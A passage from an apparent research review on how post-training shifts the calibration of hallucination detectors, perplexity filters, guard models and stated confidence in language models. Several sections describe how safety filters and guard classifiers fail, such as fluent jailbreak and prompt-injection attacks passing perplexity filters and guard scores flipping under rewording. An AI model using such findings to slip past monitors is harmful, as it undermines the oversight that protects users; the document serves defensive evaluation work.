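| Both, SFT first | 0.761 |

Detection improved, but ordinary SFT accounts for about half of the largest gain. Changes in accuracy also complicate the comparison. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69% to 61% after both kinds of training. If the new mistakes were easy to detect, AUROC could rise without the detector catching any more of the old ones.

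DPO alone gives clearer evidence because it kept accuracy within three percentage points of the original in all nine combinations. AUROC rose in eight of them. For Llama on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.816 with almost no change in accuracy. DPO can therefore help a sampling detector when the preferences favour variety, which is another reason to doubt that the algorithm itself causes repetition.

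Li and colleagues also counted the hallucinations missed at a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. SFT on varied answers reduced the misses from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. These percentages look low, because a detector with an AUROC near 0.7 would normally miss about half of all wrong answers at that threshold. They may be shares of all answers rather than of wrong answers.

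More variety can also cause false alarms on questions with several valid answers, which are common in NQ-Open. However, an operator may be able to use the fine-tuned model only as a detector, because according to Li and colleagues, its entropy also helps to detect errors in the original model's answers.

### Errors that stay the same across samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions in nine instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

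The researchers then tested four models, pairing correct answers with either self-consistent or inconsistent errors:

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because they are defined as errors on which samples agree. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers vary between samples. The drops in the other two rows are more informative. Token probability was only slightly better than guessing on average, so switching to it from sampling recovers little of the detection accuracy lost when a model repeats its errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states did better, though they also lost accuracy on self-consistent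 errors.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is about 4%. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance rises to about 40%. A detector that sampled at a higher temperature might therefore catch some of these errors.

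A second model can expose some of the remaining errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistakes on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests that widely shared misconceptions are not the main source of these errors, though Llama may answer more questions correctly because it is larger. Tan and colleagues, who tested no base models, name misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes but do not settle the question.

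### Current benchmarks

Newer comparisons do not reproduce the lead that semantic entropy had in 2024. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with two Llama instruct models and two tuned Qwen3 models. These are the average AUROCs on question answering:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
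| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy on all four models. The best detector trained on internal states scored between 0.78 and 0.82, depending on the model.

A lack of variety in the samples can't fully explain the low scores for semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer, used the same samples and did better on every model. The benchmark drew only five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used. Grouping five samples by meaning can produce only seven different entropies, so many questions tie, whereas ten samples allow about 40. The benchmark also excluded the least likely tokens during sampling, which removes some of the variety that semantic entropy needs.

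Perplexity and semantic entropy did worse on the Qwen3 models than on the Llama models. This fits Liu's finding that Qwen3 repeats itself more. But the families differ in many other ways, and *OpenHalDet* includes no base models.

The ranking also depends on the task. On mathematics, perplexity scored between 0.63 and 0.78 and semantic entropy between 0.51 and 0.62. Both were weak on summaries, where perplexity scored between 0.54 and 0.64. A detector that works on trivia may therefore be nearly useless for checking summaries.

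*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.688. Semantic entropy was on average higher for correct responses than for hallucinations. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the benchmark has 600 responses from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Hallucination rates also differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas, so a pooled score may partly reflect which area a question came from.

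### How much of the blind spot comes from tuning

Even a perfectly calibrated model sometimes repeats a wrong answer. If it gives its most common meaning a probability of c, ten samples all have that meaning with probability c¹⁰, and the meaning is wrong on a fraction 1 − c of such questions. The product, c¹⁰(1 − c), reaches its maximum of about 0.035 when c is 10/11. At temperature 1, a semantically calibrated model should therefore give the same wrong answer in all ten samples on no more than about 3.5% of questions, whatever their mix of difficulty.

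An overconfident model has no such limit. In the earlier example of a correctness reward, training raised the probability of an answer from 0.60 to 0.975, although the answer was still right only 60% of the time. This raises the chance that ten samples all give that answer from 0.6% to 78%, so the model would repeat a wrong answer ten times on about 31% of such questions.

The pilot by Li and colleagues allows a rough comparison with this limit. In their accuracy tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 27% of the SQuAD questions correctly, so 12% of its hallucinations would be about 9% of all questions. That is well above the 3.5% limit, but their main experiments used a temperature of 0.8, which raises the limit to about 5% when there are two possible answers and higher when there are more. The result suggests overconfidence but does not prove it, and it does not show that tuning was the cause.

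A base model can also exceed the limit if it is badly calibrated on the questions being asked. For example, if most of the text it learned from repeats a misconception, the model can be confident in that misconception even before tuning.

Researchers could separate the two causes by sampling the base model, with worked examples in the prompt, on questions where the tuned model repeats a wrong answer. If the base model repeats the same answer, the error probably comes from pretraining. If its answers vary, post-training removed variation that could have signaled the error. None of the detector studies here ran this test.

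Detectors can also miss fabrications in long answers for a reason that does not depend on preference tuning. Once a model has invented a detail, it builds later sentences on that detail and can be quite certain of them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims immediately after it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. The comparison leaves out supported claims, so it does not show how many of the later fabrications a detector would miss. An operator can reduce the problem by turning each claim into a separate question and sampling answers without the surrounding text, much as Farquhar and colleagues did when they checked biographies written by GPT-4.

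## Tests of perplexity filters and safety classifiers

Unlike hallucination detectors, which score a model's own answers, perplexity filters and guard models score text from other sources, such as a user's prompt, a retrieved email or another model's response. Post-training can affect these two tools differently because a filter depends on the probabilities its scoring model assigns to ordinary text, while a guard model depends on how its developers trained it to label text.

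### How a perplexity filter works

A filter can set its limit on the log perplexity of a prompt, which is the average surprise per token:

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

This average can hide a short attack string in a long prompt. Suppose 200 ordinary tokens average 3 on this scale and 20 tokens of gibberish average 8. The whole text then averages 3.45, a perplexity of about 32, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. The windowed version of the filter splits the prompt into short chunks and blocks the whole prompt if any chunk is above the limit. A ten-token chunk of the gibberish would have a perplexity of about 3,000. But a single odd name or web address can also trigger this version.

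Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions of the filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, and later studies use their filter design as the standard. Each of five chat models scored its own incoming prompts. The limit was the highest perplexity among the plainly worded harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset, so those requests could trigger the filter only when an attack string was added. Both versions caught nearly all the attack strings, missing at most 1% for any model.

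False alarms were a bigger problem. The whole-text filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The whole-text rate ranged from 2.7% with Falcon as the scorer to 11.1% with Vicuna, even though the same rule set the limit for every model. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the scoring model, though part of the spread may come from the rule itself, because one unusual request in AdvBench can determine the limit. Jain and colleagues consider blocking about one in ten harmless queries untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

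### Later tests on Gemini and six open models

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a perplexity filter against instructions that an attacker hides in retrieved data. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. The best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

On the older Gemini 1.5, the filter worked well against an attack that produced gibberish. It caught 75% of these attacks on the Flash model with no false alarms, and 68% on the Pro model with 1% false alarms. It caught 90% of another set, which the researchers developed against Gemma 2, a smaller open model, and then used on Gemini 1.5 Pro. That comparison appears to change the source of the attacks but not the scoring model, so it doesn't show whether a perplexity limit set for one scoring model would work for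 another.

Attacks written in fluent language pass perplexity filters because they are no more surprising to the model than ordinary prompts. Shi and colleagues also warn that code, mathematics and web addresses are naturally surprising and could cause many false alarms, though they did not measure how many.

A newer detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, start from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that precede every conversation. They take the median entropy of the model's next-token predictions over those instructions and the typical deviation from it. For each token of the user's message, they subtract that median from the entropy and divide by that deviation, which gives a standardized value Z. The detector then keeps a running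 total:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

One uncertain token raises the total only briefly, but a long run of them can push it over the limit.

One study tested six chat models on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to be about as surprising as the more fluent attacks. Whole-text perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, but this follows from the choice of prompts and is little guide to performance on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91, and the new detector had one between 0.82 and 0.91. The best window length varied from 1 to 15 tokens, so a length that suits one model may not suit another.

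Keeping a running total seems to matter more than using entropy. On Llama 2 7B, summing each token's surprise instead of entropy raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92.

The detector still raises many false alarms on these difficult prompts. At the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms on Llama 2 7B, about a fifth of its alarms came from harmless prompts. Given its overall score, it therefore flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a guard model. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this cut calls to the guard model by 34% to 42%, depending on the guard's version, without making detection noticeably worse.

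### Whether tuning moves the limit

All the scoring models in these three studies had been through post-training. None of the studies compares a base model with its tuned version as the scorer, and such comparisons seem to be rare. Perplexity filters have been documented to miss some fluent attacks and to flag some ordinary prompts by mistake. Tuning could plausibly also make a perplexity limit set beforehand unsuitable, but these studies did not test that.

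For example, an operator could set a perplexity limit of 100 using one version of a model and keep that limit after further tuning. The tuning would make assistant-style text more probable and other text less probable.

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished request in an assistant's style | 15 | 8 |
| Hurried message with spelling mistakes | 60 | 130 |
| Question containing code | 90 | 180 |
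| Gibberish attack string | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The filter now blocks the hurried message and the code. Attacks still score far above ordinary prompts, so any limit between 180 and 5,000 would let both through and still block the attacks. The risk of wrongly blocking prompts is greatest when the chat model scores its own prompts, as it did for Jain and colleagues, because every update to the model then also replaces the scorer.

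The real shift is probably broader than in this example. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, news and scientific papers. Perplexity rose after RLHF even on conversations with assistants. Only the models' own outputs became more predictable. The first row of the table would therefore apply to text the model wrote itself, such as a message from another copy of the same agent, while most prompts written by people would become less predictable. When Li and colleagues trained both versions further on the same kinds of text, the RLHF models remained worse at predicting it, so the shift may be hard to reverse.

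Tests on more recent models give a rough estimate of the size of tuning's effect. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had models continue short stories from *The New Yorker*, then compared the average negative log probability, a measure of surprise, of each model's own sentences with that of the story writer's. Across 11 pairs of base and instruct models, the writer's sentences scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the base model's own. After tuning, the ratio rose to as much as 3.9.

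Much of that increase came from the models' own text becoming more predictable, which would not affect a filter on human prompts. Multiplying each ratio by the model's surprise at its own text isolates the change for human text. By this estimate, tuning raised the perplexity of the stories by about 60% for Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, but by at most about 3% for Mistral Small and the largest Olmo 2. These figures are approximate because they combine medians. They may also be too low, since Sui capped the surprise of very improbable tokens, which matter most to a filter.

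A 60% rise in perplexity could make a filter flag many more ordinary prompts. Suppose the log perplexities of ordinary prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the filter's limit flags 1% of them. The same limit would flag about 6% if every perplexity rose by 60%, but still only about 1% if every perplexity rose by 3%.

Preference tuning may not be the main cause. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of a small model's own outputs at each stage of training. Perplexity fell from 7.10 to 6.32 during SFT, and then only to 6.25 with PPO or 6.15 with DPO. These figures are for the model's own text, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

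Tuning can also change which texts a model scores as most surprising, and a new limit would not correct that. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared models' surprisal scores for metaphors with people's ratings of their novelty. Instruction tuning weakened the match in most cases, although it improved it for Llama models on some datasets. If the same happens with prompts, a tuned scorer may not only need a different limit but also be worse at distinguishing unusual text from ordinary text.

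Some tools use the difference between two scorers. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes a detector of machine-written text that worked better with Falcon 7B and its instruct version than with two copies of Falcon 7B. Perplexity alone was a poor predictor of whether a person or a machine had written the text.

The system-prompt baseline in the newer detector might partly protect it from the effects of tuning. If tuning added the same amount to every entropy, subtracting the median would remove it, and if tuning multiplied every entropy by the same factor, the division would cancel it. Both corrections work only if tuning affects the system prompt and users' messages alike. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose a new limit for each model, so they did not test whether one limit would work for several. A simpler precaution is to score prompts with a separate model that stays the same when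 the chat model changes, though this requires running a second model.

### How a guard model produces a score

To compute a guard model's probability of "unsafe", a tool takes the raw scores of the two label tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and applies the softmax to them alone:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Raw scores of 4 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. This result depends only on the difference between the scores, so it is the same whether the two labels together have nearly all the model's probability or almost none of it. In the second case, the model was about to write something other than either label, perhaps because of a confusing input, but the result does not show this.

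Temperature scaling cannot move a text across a cut-off of 0.5 when there are only two labels, so it helps only if an operator uses a different cut-off or treats the score as an estimate of risk.

### Calibration of nine guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six of the models can label prompts. The table gives their ECE on seven sets of prompts, before and after three attempts to correct it:

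| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.090–0.681 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.122–0.347 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.076–0.334 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080–0.505 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
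| Aegis Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082–0.594 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044–0.338 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

On four sets of responses, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the nine models ranged from 0.114 to 0.280. The models were usually overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 0.9.

WildGuard seems to have made a different error, underconfidence, on prompts that contained jailbreak attacks. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 0.928, but its ECE was 0.349. An F1 of 0.928 means that at most about 13% of its labels were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. If both figures cover the same prompts, at least 0.21 of the ECE must come from underconfidence. WildGuard would then have labelled most of the attacks correctly but with low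 confidence. A cut-off of 0.5 would still catch them, but a stricter one chosen to reduce false alarms might miss many.

Calibration also depended on which chat model wrote the response. Under attack, Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues point out that Llama Guard's training responses came from Llama models. If a developer tunes the chat model again and its style changes, an unchanged guard may therefore become less well calibrated.

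The classifiers also showed biases on very short inputs. When the prompt was a single space, Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of about 0.99, while Aegis Guard Defensive gave it 0.29. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 0.76 when the prompt was a space and 0.18 when it was the word "unsafe".

In another test, the researchers replaced the chat model's response with a space, which cannot be harmful. The three Llama Guard models gave "safe" an average probability of about 0.63 when the user's prompt was harmless, but only 0.16 to 0.29 when it was harmful. Their scores depended partly on the prompt, although they were supposed to classify only the response. An operator who relies on such a guard may block a refusal because the request before it was harmful.

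### Why the corrections had limited success

Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it everywhere else. This lowered the average ECE for responses in eight of the nine models, but usually by less than 0.04. It raised ECE for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine on responses, from 0.114 to 0.145.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the probability the guard gives each label for an input with no content, such as a space, and divides the guard's later probabilities by these values. It gave the lowest average ECE on prompts for four of the six models, but it made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 0.995 for a space, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199 and raises a prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.67. This helps when every prompt is harmful. WildGuard's ECE fell from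 0.044 to 0.002 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of harmful requests, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

Batch calibration estimates a guard's bias from its average output over many unlabelled texts. If nearly all of those texts are harmful, the method counts a correct tendency to answer "unsafe" as bias. On SimpleSafetyTests, for example, it raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error from 0.076 to 0.249.

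None of the corrections brought any model's average ECE below 0.11. An operator with labelled texts from the guard's actual traffic may do better, since most of these temperatures were tested on data unlike the data used to fit them.

### Newer guards and judges

Good classification does not guarantee good calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but had less reliable confidence scores than a new guard, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting which label should follow the text. The paper also measures how often a guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. This may be more useful to an operator than ECE, because a second check that reviews only uncertain cases would miss those errors.

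When a guard reasons before giving a label, the label's probability can become almost useless as a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for systems that handle both images and text. The guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 0.015. In the guard that reasoned first, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false alarm rate, this guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A likely reason is that the written reasoning settles the verdict before the model reaches the label. Any remaining uncertainty would show up as different conclusions across repeated runs, which the label's probability in one run cannot measure.

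A guard's score can also change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, which could move the text across a fixed cut-off. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found such changes in Llama Guard 3, and smaller guards were even less consistent. Training the guards to give paraphrases similar scores also improved their calibration.

*ProbGuard* (2026) aims to stop harmful responses early by using the chat model's own probabilities. At each step of a response, the guard receives the 50 most probable next tokens and estimates the risk that the full response will be unsafe. Tuning changes these probabilities, so the guard could need retraining for a new version of the chat model.

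Developers can also use a general model as a judge and read the probability of its verdict, as with P(True). Shi and colleagues asked a model whether a text contained a prompt injection and raised an alarm if "yes" was more probable than "no". They mostly used ShieldGemma, a guard for harmful content, without training it for this task. It detected 64% to 98% of the attacks developed directly against Gemini, depending on the type of attack and the Gemini model, but only 47% to 60% of those carried over from Gemma 2. It also raised many false alarms, possibly because the harmless test emails were spam and resembled the harmful content it had learned to flag. The researchers suggest using a threshold fitted to an acceptable false-alarm rate instead of comparing "yes" with "no". This would work only if the judge's scores vary enough to provide such a threshold.

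### Preference tuning or training as a classifier

Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the miscalibration. Training as a classifier could be enough to produce it, because each example has one right label. SFT on one-letter answers is similar, and in an experiment by He and colleagues it made a model overconfident on unrelated questions without any preference tuning.

But this kind of training does not always do so much damage. The label-only guard had an ECE of only 0.043. The theory behind next-token training also predicts good calibration on texts like those in the training data, whereas guards often face other kinds of text, and attackers look for inputs that the developers did not expect. The wide range of ECEs for a single guard is weak evidence that this mismatch causes overconfidence, because a guard that is nearly always certain has an ECE close to its error rate, which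 would vary between benchmarks whatever the cause.

Some of the measured error may come from differences in how guard models and benchmarks define unsafe content, rather than from faulty confidence scores. If a guard correctly applies a policy that allows a request the benchmark labels unsafe, the result counts as a confident error. Recalibration could lower the guard's confidence, but the operator would still have to decide which policy to use.

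Preference tuning is a more likely cause of miscalibration in general chat models used as judges, because they have had no classifier training and their verdicts come directly from the tuned probabilities. For guards, researchers could test the effect of preference tuning with Olmo 2, whose developers released a version after each training stage. They could train the base model and each later version on the same labelled texts, then compare their calibration on new texts labelled under the same policy. If the guard built on the base model were as overconfident as the others, preference tuning would not be the cause.

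## Asking the model how confident it is

An operator who distrusts a tuned model's token probabilities can instead ask the model how confident it is. This works through any text interface, including those of closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But the stated confidence is also generated text, so post-training affects it too. Most models overstate their confidence unless developers train them to give calibrated answers. That training can help a great deal, but mainly on questions similar to those used in training.

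### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, either together with the answer or in a second message. Another is to have it choose from a scale of words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, so that "high" counted as 0.83. This conversion can create errors. If a model uses "high" for answers that are right 95% of the time, it has a calibration gap of 0.12 even though it uses the label consistently.

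P(True) also involves asking the model whether a given answer is true, but the score is the probability of the token "True". Post-training can therefore distort it like any other token probability, and the method does not work with a model whose token probabilities are unavailable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "P(True)" for a number that the model writes in a second message.

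When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it samples that number from a distribution. If it gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4, it will write one or the other at random, but an operator who can see the probabilities can use the weighted average, 82. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging this way raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on mathematics from 0.644 to 0.765 without any training, but lowered its ECE only from 0.472 to 0.442. Sampling noise and rounding therefore explain part of the poor ranking, but very little of the overconfidence.

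### The early case for asking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this approach in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities for their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Half of a large error can still be large, since halving an ECE of 0.30 leaves 0.15. The models are also several generations old.

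*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. The models' stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and usually too high. The paper suggests that models imitate how people talk about confidence. Reward models that penalize hedging could also raise stated confidence. The two papers are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be closer to the model's actual accuracy than a badly distorted token probability.

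### Asking about every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all three methods on the six pairs of base and tuned models whose answer probabilities they had compared. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time as the answer and asked for a confidence in each. Averaging their results over the six models gives these ECEs:

| Method | Base | Tuned, without chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
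| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Word scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model under every method, with or without the template.

The errors are this large because the models gave high confidence to several incompatible options. Only one option per question is right, so the four confidences should add up to about 100%. In the tuned models, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% in options that are right 25% of the time, so the ECE must be at least 0.54.

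Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every answer option, while Tian and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had given. Suppose a model answers four-option questions correctly 80% of the time and states 90% confidence in its answers, a gap of 0.10. Each of the other three options is right about 7% of the time, but the model states 60% confidence when asked about each one, a gap of 0.53. Its ECE is 0.10 on its own answers and about 0.43 over all four options. Tian and colleagues also compared two signals from the same tuned models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned models with base models. Tuning could therefore make stated confidence less calibrated than it was in the base model, yet leave it better calibrated than the tuned model's token probabilities.

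The first kind of error matters for an abstention rule, because the rule scores only the answer the model chose. The second matters more for a tool that checks claims from other sources, because the tool has to give false claims a low score.

### More confidence in its own answers

In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 when confidence was given as a percentage and 26.8 with the word scale. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have raised confidence in the user's version instead.

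The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. If a model is right 75% of the time and states 85% confidence, a cut of 18 points would bring it to 67%, nearly as far off in the other direction.

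This is less of a worry because ECE also fell, by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, in tests on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. But on GSM8K it fell by no more than 0.02 for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The wording of the percentage prompt also changed with the turn, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the turn alone.

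### A circuit that raises stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They asked two tuned 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama 3.2 family, to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged.

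The researchers measured the model's preference for high ratings just before it wrote one, by subtracting the average raw score of low numbers such as 10 and 20 from that of high numbers such as 80 and 90. In some cases this preference was much stronger after the model's own wrong answer than after the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace which links between the network's components carried the preference.

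Removing the network's 3,000 most important links, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The main components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and each model used largely the same ones for different sets of questions. This suggests that the models default to high ratings largely regardless of the question.

Changing the activity of ten components lowered the Qwen model's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111. For the Llama model, replacing their activity with a fixed average lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. The Llama result may be less useful than it looks, because ECE doesn't measure whether the corrected confidences still separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.161, about what a model would get by being right on 20% of the questions and stating 20% confidence every time.

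Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen this tendency, but they did not look for the circuit in base models.

### Newer models without special training

Stated confidence from larger, more recent models may rank answers much better. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. The confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Agreement with three further samples had much lower AUROCs, 0.765 and 0.790. In 6 of the 17 errors, all three samples repeated the mistake.

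The ECEs were also low, at 0.029 and 0.048, but these are weak evidence. The models got 91% and 92% of the questions right, so a model that always stated 95% would have had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04. The AUROCs are more impressive, though they depend on only 17 errors. The researchers rechecked only the answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, and changed seven to right, so any wrong answer that the scoring had accepted would still be counted as right.

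The confidence scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. They kept each answer fixed and either paraphrased the confidence question or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. This changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An operator who rewords the question should therefore choose a new threshold, just as they should after changing the model.

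### What rewarding correctness does to stated confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 after RLVR. The paper does not name the measure behind these figures, but it was probably token probability rather than stated confidence, because the overconfidence scores given with them (0.312 before training and 0.362 after) match the paper's results for token probabilities. The paper defines that measure as the product of all the token probabilities, which would be close to zero for a long solution, so the figures are more likely an average per token. If so, the rise means that the model gave higher probabilities, on average, to the tokens in its own solutions after training.

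Stated confidence changed less consistently. Fan and colleagues also measured it before and after training with a reward for correctness only, as did Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. All three studies used Qwen3-8B on mathematics:

| Study | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
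| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Wang and colleagues | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Fan and colleagues | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all three studies, but so did the error rate, which limits how large overconfidence can be. Dividing ECE by the error rate measures overconfidence relative to the number of errors. After training, this ratio rose slightly in the first two studies, from 0.81 to 0.87 and from 0.84 to 0.88, and fell from 0.84 to 0.68 in the third. These results fit a reward that does not depend on the model's stated confidence. The studies used different prompts and test sets, which may explain why the third differs.

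### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can make the reward depend on stated confidence. The best-known method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

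| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At c = p the average reward is p², so the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

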